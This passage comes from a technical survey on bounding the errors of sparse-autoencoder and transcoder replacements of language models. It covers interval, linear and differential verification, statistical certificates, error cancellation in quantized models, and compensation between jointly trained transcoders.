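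‖x′ − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − f(x)‖ + (1 + L) · ‖d‖ + sum of θ_j · ‖v_j‖ over the features that cross

In the example above, a single crossing with a threshold of 0.5 and a decoder direction of length 1 raises the bound from 0.31 to 0.81. To use this formula for a whole region of inputs, we need to know which features can cross their thresholds within it. A shift of length r changes a feature's score by at most r times the length of the feature's row in W_enc, so a feature cannot cross if its score is further than that from its threshold.

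## Interval bounds, difference bounds and statistical certificates

A layer-by-layer proof with error allowances needs a local error bound D_l that holds for a whole region of inputs, and bounds from Lipschitz constants are often too loose to use. Neural network verification, the field that proves properties of a network for all inputs in a region, has methods that track each neuron separately. Some also bound the difference between two networks directly.

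### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit. It starts from limits on the input and works out new ones layer by layer. For a linear layer Wx + b, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, give the rule

lower limit = W⁺ · (lower limit of x) + W⁻ · (upper limit of x) + b

upper limit = W⁺ · (upper limit of x) + W⁻ · (lower limit of x) + b

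where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The limits swap places for negative weights because a larger input then makes the output smaller. For example, if x_1 lies in [0, 1] and x_2 in [−1, 2], then 2x_1 − 3x_2 + 1 lies between 0 − 6 + 1 = −5 and 2 + 3 + 1 = 6.

ReLU never falls when its input rises, so we can apply it to both bounds of an interval. For example, the interval from −5 to 6 becomes 0 to 6. The same works for JumpReLU, so the bounds stay finite even across its jump, where no Lipschitz constant exists.

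The limits for each neuron are exact if the layer's inputs can vary independently. In later layers the inputs usually can't, because they depend on the same earlier values, and intervals don't record that dependence. Suppose one layer copies x, which lies in [0, 1], to two neurons, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the interval rule gives [−1, 1].

The excess grows with depth. Consider a layer that computes

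(a, b) → ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

This layer leaves the length of every vector unchanged, and applying it twice returns the original vector. If a and b start in [−1, 1], they are in that range again after 12 layers. But the interval rule widens the range by a factor of √2 at every layer and ends at [−64, 64]. After the first layer, the first coordinate can reach √2 only if a = b = 1, and the second coordinate is then 0. The intervals allow both coordinates to be √2, so the next layer's limits have to cover a combination that never occurs. A Lipschitz bound would be tighter here because the layer's Lipschitz constant is 1.

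### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this excess by keeping formulas instead of numbers. It works backwards from the output and bounds it below and above with linear functions of the network's input. It turns these functions into an interval only at the end, so terms such as x − x cancel first. Boetius and colleagues note that the method is exact for any composition of linear functions. It therefore finds the true factor of 1, instead of 100, for the earlier pair of matrices that undo each other's stretching.

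ReLU is linear only where its input keeps the same sign. If the sign can change within the region, the method encloses ReLU between two straight lines. One possible choice for an input z between −1 and 1 is

z/2 ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1/2

The lines are 0.5 apart, and this uncertainty carries over into the bounds for later layers. A verifier can remove it by treating positive and negative z as separate cases, because ReLU is exactly linear in each. But n such neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases. α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, combines linear bounds with case splitting.

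### Two networks apart or together

We can compare a network with its replacement by bounding each network's output and then comparing the ranges. Suppose x lies in [0, 1] and layer 1 outputs (x, x). The replacement layer adds an error of at most 0.1 to each coordinate. Layer 2 is unchanged and computes 3h_1 − 3h_2.

| Method | Original output | Replacement output | Largest difference allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
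| Intervals for each network apart | −3 to 3 | −3.6 to 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Intervals for the difference | – | – | 0.6 |
| True values | 0 | −0.6 to 0.6 | 0.6 |

The second row follows from the errors alone. If they are d_1 and d_2, the outputs differ by 3d_1 − 3d_2 for every x. Each error lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the difference is at most 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Errors of 0.1 and −0.1 reach this value, so the bound is exact. Bounding each network separately would allow a difference of 6 even if the replacement were perfect, because the original's interval is already 6 wide.

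Linear bounds would also give 0.6 in this example, since they express both outputs in terms of the same x, but they can be too loose when the networks contain a ReLU. Suppose both networks contain the same neuron with the same input z between −1 and 1. The two copies always give the same output, but a verifier that encloses each copy separately has to allow for one on the lower line and the other on the upper line, a difference of 0.5. Every further neuron of this kind can add more. A difference bound stays at 0. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example of this type where tracking the difference proves two networks equivalent and separate bounds don't.

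### Differential verification

Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced this approach in *ReluDiff* (2020) under the name differential verification. They compared their tool with two general verifiers that had to analyse both networks as a single combined one. For a linear layer, the method updates the difference d between the two networks' activations as follows:

new d = W d + (W − Ŵ) x̂ + (b − b̂)

W and b are the original layer's weights and bias, Ŵ and b̂ are the new layer's, and x̂ is the new layer's input. The first term is inherited error, and the other two together are the local error on the shifted input. This splits the error the same way as the shifted-input recurrence, but keeps the sign and size of every coordinate instead of only the length of the error vector.

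For a ReLU, the rule depends on the signs of the two inputs. If both are positive, the difference passes through unchanged. If both are negative, both outputs are 0 and the difference disappears, as *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also points out. A bound that used only the ReLU's Lipschitz constant of 1 would keep the full difference. If either sign can change within the region, the new difference lies between 0 and the old one, so a neuron never enlarges it.

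*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) combines this idea with zonotopes in a tool called VeryDiff. A zonotope represents each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1, so x in [0, 1] becomes 0.5 + 0.5u. Two neurons whose expressions share u remain linked, so 3x − 3x is 0. VeryDiff computes one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference. If the bound is too loose, VeryDiff cuts the input region in half and tries again on each half.

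The tool can check two standard kinds of equivalence over a region X:

- ε-equivalence: for every x in X, the two networks' outputs differ by less than ε.
- Top-1 equivalence: for every x in X, both networks give their highest score to the same class.

Both problems are coNP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, VeryDiff did well on pairs of small networks where the second was a pruned version of the first, in some cases after further training.

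| Networks | Hidden layers | Property | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 5 of 50 neurons | Outputs within 0.05 | 150 of 306 | 121 of 306 |
| Handwritten digits, 784 inputs | 2 of 100 neurons | Outputs within 1.0 | 352 of 701 | 175 of 701 |
| Particle classification, 16 inputs | 2 to 4 of 20 to 80 neurons | Same class if the original is confident | 77 | 18 |

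For the aircraft networks, VeryDiff also found counterexamples in 153 cases, leaving only 3 undecided. For the digit networks, it found counterexamples in 62 cases and left 287 undecided within the two-minute limit per case. When Teuber and colleagues switched off only the difference zonotope, the tool proved about one fifteenth as many digit cases. In a separate test of a weaker property, which covers only one of the outputs, the networks had up to three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 2.9 million weights.

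Tracking the difference did not help with top-1 equivalence and even slowed the tool down. Suppose the difference bound shows that the gap between the two highest scores changes by at most 0.2. This proves that both networks choose the same top class wherever the original's gap is larger than 0.2. But top-1 equivalence also has to hold for inputs where the gap is almost zero, and a change of 0.2 could reverse the order of those scores.

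Teuber and colleagues therefore proposed δ-top-1 equivalence, which requires both networks to output the same class only where the original gives its top class a probability of at least δ. The top score then leads every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. A difference bound proves equivalence for this δ if it shows that no such lead can shrink by 2.2 or more. The last row of the table uses this definition. For a language model, δ-top-1 equivalence would guarantee an unchanged top token wherever the original gives that token a probability of at least δ.

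These methods work best when the two networks are very similar. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) says that difference bounds are tighter if the networks have the same architecture and similar weights. It extends VeryDiff to networks in which polynomials replace the activation functions. The neurons of the two networks still correspond one to one, so the extension needs only the slope of the activation function and its largest distance from the polynomial.

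A transcoder has no such correspondence with its MLP. It may have tens of thousands of features where the MLP has a few thousand neurons, and its weights are entirely different. Differential verification therefore helps little inside the replaced MLP. It works better on the linear maps that the replacement leaves unchanged, because W − Ŵ is zero there and only the inherited error remains. A complete proof would need another way to bound the local error at each transcoder.

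### A network stacked beside its circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a general verifier, α,β-CROWN, to compare networks with their circuits. A circuit here is a subset of the network's neurons or filters that should reproduce its behaviour on some inputs when everything else is fixed at a constant such as zero. The researchers combined the network and the circuit into one ordinary network by placing them side by side, giving them a shared input, and joining their outputs. The verifier can then try to prove that their scores for the correct class differ by no more than a tolerance for every input in the region.

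Their algorithm starts with the whole network and goes through its components from the last layer to the first, removing a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still agrees with the original. For comparison, they also ran it with a test on sample images instead of the proof, then checked whether the resulting circuits agreed with the network throughout each region, a set of small boxes around three images.

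| Images | Components in the network | Kept in certified circuit | Time per certified circuit | Sample-tested circuits that agreed over the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 15.8 | 612 s | 19.2% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 19.2 | 2,971 s | 46.5% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 29.6 | 991 s | 27.6% |
| Runways | 8 filters | 6.8 | 180 s | 9.5% |

All the certified circuits agreed with the network over the region, which follows from how the algorithm builds them. The last column shows that most circuits that matched the network on the sample images failed on at least one slightly altered image. These circuits had nearly as many components as the certified ones, and finding them took less than half a second on average. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of checks that the verifier could not finish in time.

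The guarantee is fairly weak. The tolerance was 2 for digits and photographs and 5 for traffic signs. A change of 2 in one score can alter the odds between two classes by a factor of about 7, and a change of 5 by a factor of about 150. The proof also covers only the score of the correct class, so the circuit may predict a different class from the network.

The circuits quickly became less useful as the region grew. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel of a digit to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the certified circuits kept 28.8 of the 31 neurons on average and took 1,700 seconds to find. None of the sample-tested circuits agreed with the network over the larger region.

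In a second experiment, the removed components could take any activations that inputs in the region can produce, instead of a constant. This is closer to a replacement model, where a component has to work alongside others whose outputs have shifted. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with ordinary constants stayed within the tolerance. The verifier could again find circuits that always stayed within it.

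The digit network has 10,479 parameters and the traffic-sign network about 273,000. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has about 124 million, roughly 450 times as many as the traffic-sign network. It also contains attention and normalisation, which multiply or divide activations by one another and are harder to bound than a ReLU.

### Worst-case bounds inside GPT-2

Worst-case bounds are feasible for single layers of a language model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, computed them for the SAEs and transcoders of GPT-2. They changed words in a sentence to synonyms, recorded the activations at each layer, and took the region that contains all weighted averages of these activations. At each layer, they then built a network that computes the difference between the original and its approximation. They used a verifier to search for the smallest upper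 bound δ that it could prove for every coordinate of this difference across the region. An adversarial attack, which searched for inputs with large differences, gave a lower bound on the true maximum.

For the SAE at layer 1, the verifier proved a typical bound of less than 1 per coordinate. GPT-2's stream has 768 coordinates, so the bound still allows an error of length up to √768 ≈ 28 for a single token. Ladner and Althoff note that changing the words moved the original model's activations by similar amounts.

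The bounds were larger for transcoders than for SAEs and grew in later layers. The errors the attack found also grew, so the increase doesn't come only from a loose verifier. Ladner and Althoff then retrained the SAE at layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the proven difference. This lowered the bound by about 90%, and the SAE also used 81% fewer features per token. However, the verifier could prove for only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features on the original sentence that they stay among the strongest throughout the region.

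These results provide the D_l that the inductive procedure needs, but only for regions built from recorded activations. To join the layers into one proof, the region at each layer must contain everything the previous layer can produce. Ladner and Althoff propose this as the next step and report that their region at layer 6, for example, is still about five times too small. Their plan follows the original model's activations, so for a replacement model that passes its errors on, the regions would also have to include the accumulated error.

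The same kind of check has been run on single layers of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The main obstacle is therefore now the way the proven regions widen as they pass through attention and MLPs, rather than the size of one layer.

### A statistical certificate for one SAE

A statistical guarantee avoids this problem because it doesn't cover every input. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace the activation at one layer with its SAE reconstruction, leave the later layers unchanged, and measure the loss on a random sample of text. They use this loss to derive an upper bound on the original model's average loss. The bound is informative only if the model with the SAE predicts text well enough.

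They first run the SAE on 2.24 million tokens and collect every feature that becomes active into a pool. Let M be the original model and P the model with an SAE that may use only features from this pool. Then

R(M) ≤ R(P) + G + Δ · η

R is the average loss on text from the same source. G is the average absolute difference in loss between M and the model with the unrestricted SAE. The last term covers new text that needs a feature outside the pool, which occurs with probability η and can change the loss by at most Δ. To keep Δ finite, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix every prediction with an equal share of random guessing, which adds at most 1 bit to the loss per token.

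A sample gives only estimates of these quantities, so the certificate adds a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens give

6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748 ≈ 7.92 bits

where the last number is the margin. With 95% confidence, the original model's average loss is at most 7.92 bits per token. Guessing evenly among all tokens would give 16.97 bits. The authors call a certificate non-vacuous, or informative, if it lies below this value.

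| Model and layer | Loss of the original | Loss with the SAE | Certificate from 10,000 sequences | Even guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 8.28 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 7.72 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 7.92 | 16.97 |

All three certificates are informative in this sense. The rows differ in layer and SAE type as well as model, so they don't show that larger models are harder to certify. Anyone who only wants to bound the original model's loss can measure it directly and get a tighter result, about 5.5 bits for Llama. The certificate is meant to test whether the SAE preserves enough information to reach a similar conclusion.

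Uniform guessing is a low standard for this test. The SAE's damage enters the certificate about twice, once in R(P) and once in G, but Llama's loss is almost 12 bits below that of uniform guessing. An SAE can therefore raise the loss by several bits and still receive an informative certificate, as the results for other layers of Llama show.

| Layer with the SAE | G, in bits | KL divergence, in bits | Same top token | Certificate with unlimited data |
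|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 12.05 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 12 | 6.84 | 7.70 | 14.7% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 5.45 | 5.93 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 3.45 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 2.61 | 2.96 | 46.6% | 10.72 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

At layer 20, the certificate is well below 16.97 bits, although the model with the SAE has the same top token as the original only 36% of the time. At layers 4 to 16, no amount of data would bring the certificate below the level of random guessing.

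Early SAEs could do worse either because they reconstruct activations less accurately or because more layers follow that can amplify the error. To separate these causes, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran the original and the reconstructed activation through the next layers and measured the KL divergence after each number of steps. At layers 4 and 8, the reconstruction alone already caused a noticeable divergence, which rose steeply within one or two layers and ended above 11 bits. At layers 12 to 20, the divergence began lower but kept growing. At layers 24 to 30, it began low and stayed almost flat. The later SAEs thus had smaller initial errors and less amplification.

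Part of the damage may come from keeping 64 features per token for every model, because the Llama SAEs normally use 192. Changing this number had a large effect at layer 30. A stricter version of the certificate, which holds for every possible pool of the same size, became informative after about 1,000 sequences with 128 features and only after about 774,000 with 16. In GPT-2 Small, the certificates for SAEs at different layers were close together, so strong amplification of early errors is not a general rule.

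Unlike a worst-case bound, the certificate guarantees nothing about individual inputs. For layer 30 of Llama, the estimate of G and its margin allow an average gap of about 1.2 bits, so up to 12% of sequences could still have a gap of 10 bits or more. The method also compares the average loss of each whole sequence, so a rise on one token can cancel a fall on another.

The certificate also covers only one replaced layer, whose input is always clean. The inequality R(M) ≤ R(P) + G + Δ · η rests on a comparison that works for any two models, so a similar bound could cover a model with every layer replaced. That bound would require running the fully replaced model on new text and measuring its loss. The certificates for the separate layers could not substitute for this measurement, because none of them includes the effect of shifted inputs.

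Finally, the guarantee applies only to text from the same source as the sample, in this case English web pages. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones and measured again, the certificates were still informative, but on sequences of entirely random tokens they were vacuous for all three models.

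## When errors from different layers cancel

The bounds so far use only the lengths of errors, so they must cover the worst case, in which an inherited error and a new one point the same way. In a real run, the two can partly cancel.

### An exact identity

Let d = ĥ_(l−1) − h_(l−1) be the error that layer l inherits. The original and the replacement model each carry their stream through the skip connection and add an update to it. If u is the difference between the two updates, the error after the layer is d + u. Its squared length gives

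e_l² − e_(l−1)² = ‖u‖² + 2 d·u

where d·u is the inner product of the two vectors. The squared error grows by the squared length of the update error, plus or minus a term that depends on direction. Suppose the inherited error is (3, 0):

| Update error u | Relation to d | Error after the layer | Its length | Growth of the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | reinforcing | (4, 0) | 4 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
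| (0, 1) | unrelated | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| (−1, 0) | opposing | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 − 6 = −5 |

The triangle inequality always allows for the first row. If the update errors are unrelated to the inherited ones, their squares simply add up.

When the inherited error d is larger than the new error u, even slight opposition between them has a large effect on how much the squared error grows. For u = (−0.1, 1), the cosine between u and d is only about −0.1, but the squared error grows by 0.41 instead of the 1.01 it would grow by if u and d were perpendicular, a reduction of about 60%.

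### Opposing errors in a quantized model

Quantized language models provide the best measurements, because quantization replaces every layer with a low-precision copy. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights in all 64 layers of Qwen3-32B to a 4-bit format, and did the same to randomly initialised copies of the model. Rounding changed the weight matrices by about 9.5% of their size in both cases, but the final accumulated error was 5.5 times as large in the random models as in the pretrained one.

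In the random models, the errors were almost completely unrelated, and the term 2 d·u did not exceed 0.16% of ‖u‖² at any layer. In the pretrained model, this term was mostly negative, and over the first 48 layers it cancelled 50.2% of the summed squared update errors.

The stream also gets longer with depth, so Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation for the error relative to the stream's length. A layer adds to this relative error if its update has a larger relative error than the stream it joins. Over all 64 layers, opposing errors cancelled 63.4% of the relative error added this way. Another 18.4% disappeared because many updates point partly along the stream and lengthen it, which makes the same error smaller relative to the stream.

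To test whether the opposition limits the error, Chen and colleagues changed the direction of the update errors in layers 17 to 48, where the opposition is strongest. When they turned each update error perpendicular to the inherited one and kept its length, the final relative error rose by a factor of 2.94. When they reversed every update error that opposed the inherited one, it rose by a factor of 8.41. Part of the rise is indirect. In the perpendicular test, the layers received worse inputs and so added 4.3 times as much error of their own. Reversing errors may also push the model into states it would never otherwise reach, so the perpendicular test better measures the opposition's effect.

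### Where the opposition comes from

Chen and colleagues used the clean-input form of the recurrence to split each update error into the layer's response to its changed input and its local error on the clean input. The two parts had similar lengths, but the response accounted for 99.9% of the opposition to the inherited error. The local error was nearly perpendicular to the inherited error at every layer.

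Each layer's response partly cancels the error it inherits, but the layer's own local error is unrelated to that error, so the local errors of different layers don't cancel one another directly. For example, suppose a layer inherits an error of (3, 0), responds with (−0.3, 0) and makes a local error of (0, 1). The new error is (2.7, 1), with a length of 2.88. The quantization bound with factors 1 + K, where K = 0.1 here, gives a limit of 1.1 × 3 + 1 = 4.3, because it counts the response as adding to the inherited error.

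Models learn this behaviour during pretraining. In OLMo3 and Pythia, the opposition was close to zero at the start of training and grew stronger at later checkpoints. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in models without any replacement. In five of seven model families, each layer's update partly reverses the previous layer's update, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The correction is larger when the earlier layer contributes more. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit.

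GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this pattern. Chen and colleagues did not test either family, so it is not known whether GPT-2, which many studies of sparse autoencoders use, dampens errors.

The opposition also holds only on average. The figures above exclude about 0.3% of text positions, across several models and kinds of text, where the lengths of the two streams differ by more than half at some layer. Including these positions lowered the average share of error that the opposition cancels from 50.4% to 30.4%. The mechanism apparently weakens when an error becomes very large. A worst-case proof could use it only by showing that it holds for every input in the region.

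### Small losses in accuracy and many changed tokens

Quantization lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B by only 0.43 percentage points on average over six benchmarks. On C4, a collection of web text, it changed the most likely next token at 10.7% of positions.

The two results are compatible. The benchmarks compare the probabilities of a few possible answers, so many changes in those probabilities don't affect the score, and new mistakes can offset corrected ones. Two of the six scores rose slightly, and most of the average loss came from one benchmark that fell by 2.4 points. The KL divergence on C4 was also small, at 0.045, which suggests many of the changed tokens were ones where the top candidates had nearly equal probabilities.

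A replacement model meant to explain individual predictions should be held to a stricter standard than benchmark accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared the models on fixed text rather than text they generated themselves. If the two models chose differently 10.7% of the time, independently at each token, they would agree on ten tokens in a row only about a third of the time.

The step from the final stream to the token scores also weakens the error. After normalisation, the error mostly rotates the final vector, by 12.5° on average, but the vector's angle to each token's row in the final matrix changes by only 0.16° on average. In a space with thousands of dimensions, rotating a vector in a random direction barely changes its angle to any given row. The bound R · e_L on the change in scores assumes instead that the whole error points along one row.

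### The gain of each layer

*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* measures how much each layer amplifies the error it inherits. If R_l is the squared relative error after layer l, its approximation is

R_l ≈ G_l · R_(l−1) + Q_l

Q_l is the squared relative local error on clean inputs. The original layer amplifies the inherited error when the gain G_l is above 1 and shrinks it when G_l is below 1. G_l already includes any opposition, because the layer map includes the skip connection.

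The formula leaves out the inner products between inherited and local errors, yet it closely reproduced the measured errors in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that local errors are unrelated to inherited ones. At every depth, inherited error made up most of the total.

The smaller models amplified errors throughout their middle layers. The larger ones mostly preserved errors or shrank them slightly, except in a few isolated layers. Gains multiply across layers, as Lipschitz constants do, so this difference compounds with depth.

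With 3-bit weights, the smallest model kept 31% of its benchmark performance above chance, and the largest kept 88%. The larger models also made smaller local errors, so the gain explains only part of the difference. With 2-bit weights, no model kept more than 9%.

Unlike a Lipschitz constant, G_l describes only the errors that occurred on the test texts. It can show which layers amplify errors, but it has to be measured again for a new kind of replacement.

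### Correcting inherited errors

Some quantization methods try to remove inherited errors. Before rounding a layer, they adjust its weights so that its output on the shifted input matches the original layer's output on the clean input.

Correcting a layer for the error in an earlier one can make the result worse if the two layers' errors would have cancelled. In an example from Guo, two layers each multiply by 1, and the input is 1. Rounding adds 0.1 to the first weight and subtracts 0.1 from the second, so the output without a correction is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The correction changes the second weight to 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909 before rounding, so the same rounding error makes it 0.809 and the output 0.89. The output error rises from 0.01 to 0.11. If both rounding errors are 0.1, the correction instead lowers the output error from 0.21 to 0.11.

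The example disproves a published guarantee that such corrections never hurt. Guo also proved that the corrections don't increase the mean squared error in linear networks if each rounding error averages to zero regardless of the earlier ones and has the same typical size with and without the correction.

Harmful cases seem to be rare in practice. Guo measured the ratio of the inner product of inherited and new errors to the squared size of the part of the inherited error that the correction can remove. A half-strength correction does harm only when this ratio is above 0.75, and it never exceeded 0.07 in two language models with 135 and 160 million parameters. On two models with 8 billion parameters, a half-strength correction improved predictions in all 12 tests.

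A correction fitted on one text can fail on another. In the 160-million-parameter model, the correction reduced the error of every weight matrix on the text used for fitting, but increased the error of 11 or 12 of the 48 matrices on other text. The same could happen to sparse replacements that have been trained so that their errors compensate for one another.

### When the same layers run repeatedly

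A looped transformer runs the same group of layers several times, feeding each pass's output into the next. In an ordinary model, one layer may amplify a direction that the next one shrinks, but in a looped model an error that keeps its direction is amplified by the same factor on every pass. If that factor is 1.5 and there are four passes, an error in the first pass's output grows by a factor of 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 over the remaining three.

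Fang and colleagues found that the relative error of a quantized looped model, Ouro 1.4B, grew over its four passes, rising sharply near the transitions between them. *LoopQuant* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested standard quantization methods on a reasoning version of the larger Ouro 2.6B, using 4 bits for both weights and activations. The original model solved 73.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the versions quantized with these methods solved between 20.9% and 58.7%. The paper's own method, which includes training on the quantized model's shifted states, reached 72.0%.

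These losses can't be attributed to looping alone, because the tests had no comparable model without loops and because rounding activations as well as weights adds error. In another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, fitting the quantization to the activations of all passes lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy) from 47.39 to 28.41. The later step that trains on shifted states lowered it only from 27.05 to 25.84.

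Later errors can do more harm than early ones. For Huginn, which made six passes in this test, Zhao and colleagues got the best result with 4-bit activations in the first three passes and 8-bit activations in the last three. Perplexity was 12.47, compared with 13.82 for 6 bits throughout. A bound with a Lipschitz constant above 1 would instead give the early passes the most weight.

### Whether sparse replacements benefit too

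No one appears to have published measurements of d·u for models that run on SAEs or transcoders, although the calculation requires only the activations of both models on the same text. There are three reasons the quantization results may not carry over to these models.

First, the opposition comes from how a layer responds to an error in its input. A quantized layer has nearly the same weights as the original, so it responds in nearly the same way. A transcoder can respond quite differently from the MLP it replaces. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, their Jacobians had low similarity. The original attention blocks remain and may still oppose errors, but Patrawala and colleagues found that attention and MLPs together produce the corrections between layers.

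Second, sparse replacements make larger errors. The Gemma Scope SAEs left about 12% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B unexplained, so a typical error is about 0.35 times the activation's distance from the average. In Qwen3-32B, the quantization error after all 64 layers was about 0.25 times as long as the stream. Later layers may therefore be unable to correct the larger errors from sparse replacements. Llama-3-8B, for example, amplified the errors of early SAEs, even though Patrawala and colleagues found corrections between layers in the Llama 3 family.

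Third, the errors have structure. Rounding errors had no consistent direction relative to inherited errors, whereas SAE errors are partly predictable from the activation. Neighbouring dictionaries may also lack the same features. Suppose layers 3 and 4 each add 0.3 to the stream along a direction that neither transcoder can write to. The replacement model's stream ends up 0.6 short in that direction. If layer 4 instead removes the 0.3 that layer 3 added, the two omissions cancel. In either case, checking each layer separately would give a local error of 0.3 for both transcoders.

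## Inputs shifted by earlier replacements

Most sparse replacements are trained on clean inputs, but in a replacement model, all except the first receive inputs shifted by earlier replacements. Researchers can measure how much this matters by testing the same replacements under different protocols.

### Three test protocols

| Protocol | MLPs replaced | Input to each transcoder | What raises the loss |
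|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | One at a time | Clean | One local error |
| Clean-input | All | Clean, from the original model running alongside | All the local errors on clean inputs |
| Error-propagating | All | Shifted | The same errors, plus each transcoder's response to shifted inputs |

Exact replacements would score the same on all three. The first transcoder always receives a clean input. If it returns exactly what the MLP it replaces would, the residual stream is unchanged, so the second transcoder also receives a clean input, and so on through the network.

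A gap between the protocols shows that the replacements are not exact, and where the gap appears suggests the cause. If the clean-input loss rises by more than the single-layer increases combined, errors from different layers make each other worse. If the error-propagating loss is higher still, the transcoders may approximate the MLPs poorly on shifted inputs, or the MLPs themselves may amplify errors.

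Agreement between the protocols proves less, because they will agree even if the transcoders are exact only on the clean inputs in the test. Transcoders that had memorised those inputs would score perfectly under all three protocols and could still fail on any other text.

### Transcoders outside their own protocol

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares the protocols on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The researchers replaced its MLPs with transcoders that use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features per token. They set this average to 8, 16 or 32 and trained all the transcoders to minimise the KL divergence of the model's output. They trained some transcoders one at a time, with the other three MLPs left in place, and others together, either on clean inputs or on inputs that carried errors from earlier transcoders.

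| Training | Rise in cross-entropy under the same protocol | Rise under a different protocol |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four in place |
| Together, on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | About 2.9–3.5 with errors passed on |
| Together, with errors passed on | 0.32 at best | About 1.6–2.2 on clean inputs |

A rise of 0.18 means the model's probability for the actual next token falls by a factor of about 1.2 on geometric average, and a rise of 2.9 means it falls by a factor of 18. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

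The joint damage was closest to the sum of the individual damages for the transcoders trained one at a time. Four times the damage from a single replacement is 0.52 to 0.76, and the measured joint damage was 0.56 to 0.99. If the ends of the two ranges belong to the same transcoders, the joint damage was 8% to 30% larger than the sum. The researchers attribute the joint damage to errors from other layers, which these transcoders were not trained on.

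They attribute the much larger failures in the other two rows to compensation. A transcoder trained alongside others learns its MLP's function mixed with a correction for the errors the other transcoders usually make. Those errors change under a different protocol, so the correction no longer fits.

The first two rows of the table are evidence that unfamiliar inputs, which could also cause such failures, are not the whole explanation. Both groups were trained only on clean inputs, with the same kind of loss. Yet with all four transcoders in place, the first group lost at most 0.99, while the second lost at least 2.9 once errors were passed on. The groups differed in whether the other replacements were present during training. The second group's best result for four MLPs, 0.18, is hardly worse than the first group's best result for one, which also suggests compensation.

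A test that replaces only a few layers can miss the problem of shifted inputs. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* reports that an image classifier stayed close to its normal accuracy when transcoders replaced its last two or last five MLPs, but accuracy fell when they replaced all the MLPs for all parts of the image. The paper cites the difficulty of replacing the early layers. However, the full replacement also passes errors through more transcoders, and separating the two causes would require testing each early transcoder on its own.

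### How a later layer learns to compensate

A small example shows why each kind of training gives the best results under its own protocol. Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1. The first MLP adds 1, giving 2. The second MLP returns its input, which the skip connection adds to the stream, giving 4. The first transcoder always adds 1.1 instead of 1. The table shows the error in the final value for three versions of the second transcoder.

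| Second transcoder returns | Only layer 2 replaced | Both replaced, clean inputs | Both replaced, errors passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its input, like the MLP | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Its input minus 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Its input minus 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

Training on the final value selects whichever version has zero error in that value under the protocol used for training. Only single-layer training selects the faithful copy. Clean inputs don't prevent compensation, because the first transcoder's error still reaches the output through the skip connection, where the second transcoder can cancel it.

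A later transcoder can cancel the first error here because that error is always 0.1, but it could not cancel one that varied at random. Real errors fall between these two cases, since Engels and colleagues found that the errors of sparse autoencoders are partly predictable from the activation.

### Keeping part of the original weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* mainly covers a different kind of replacement, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD expresses each of the model's 24 weight matrices, including those in attention, as a sum of simple pieces, rather than training a new function for each MLP. Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction. A separate network selects the pieces needed for each token, on average 205 of the roughly 10,000 in use.

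When the researchers replaced the MLPs with the selected pieces, cross-entropy rose by about 0.32 to 0.42 under all three protocols. They give two reasons for this stability. First, training switched off unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, in random subsets of the matrices, so the method had to work with many combinations of intact and altered layers. Second, the pieces sum to the original weights and feed the original activation function, so the replacement carries out part of the MLP's own computation.

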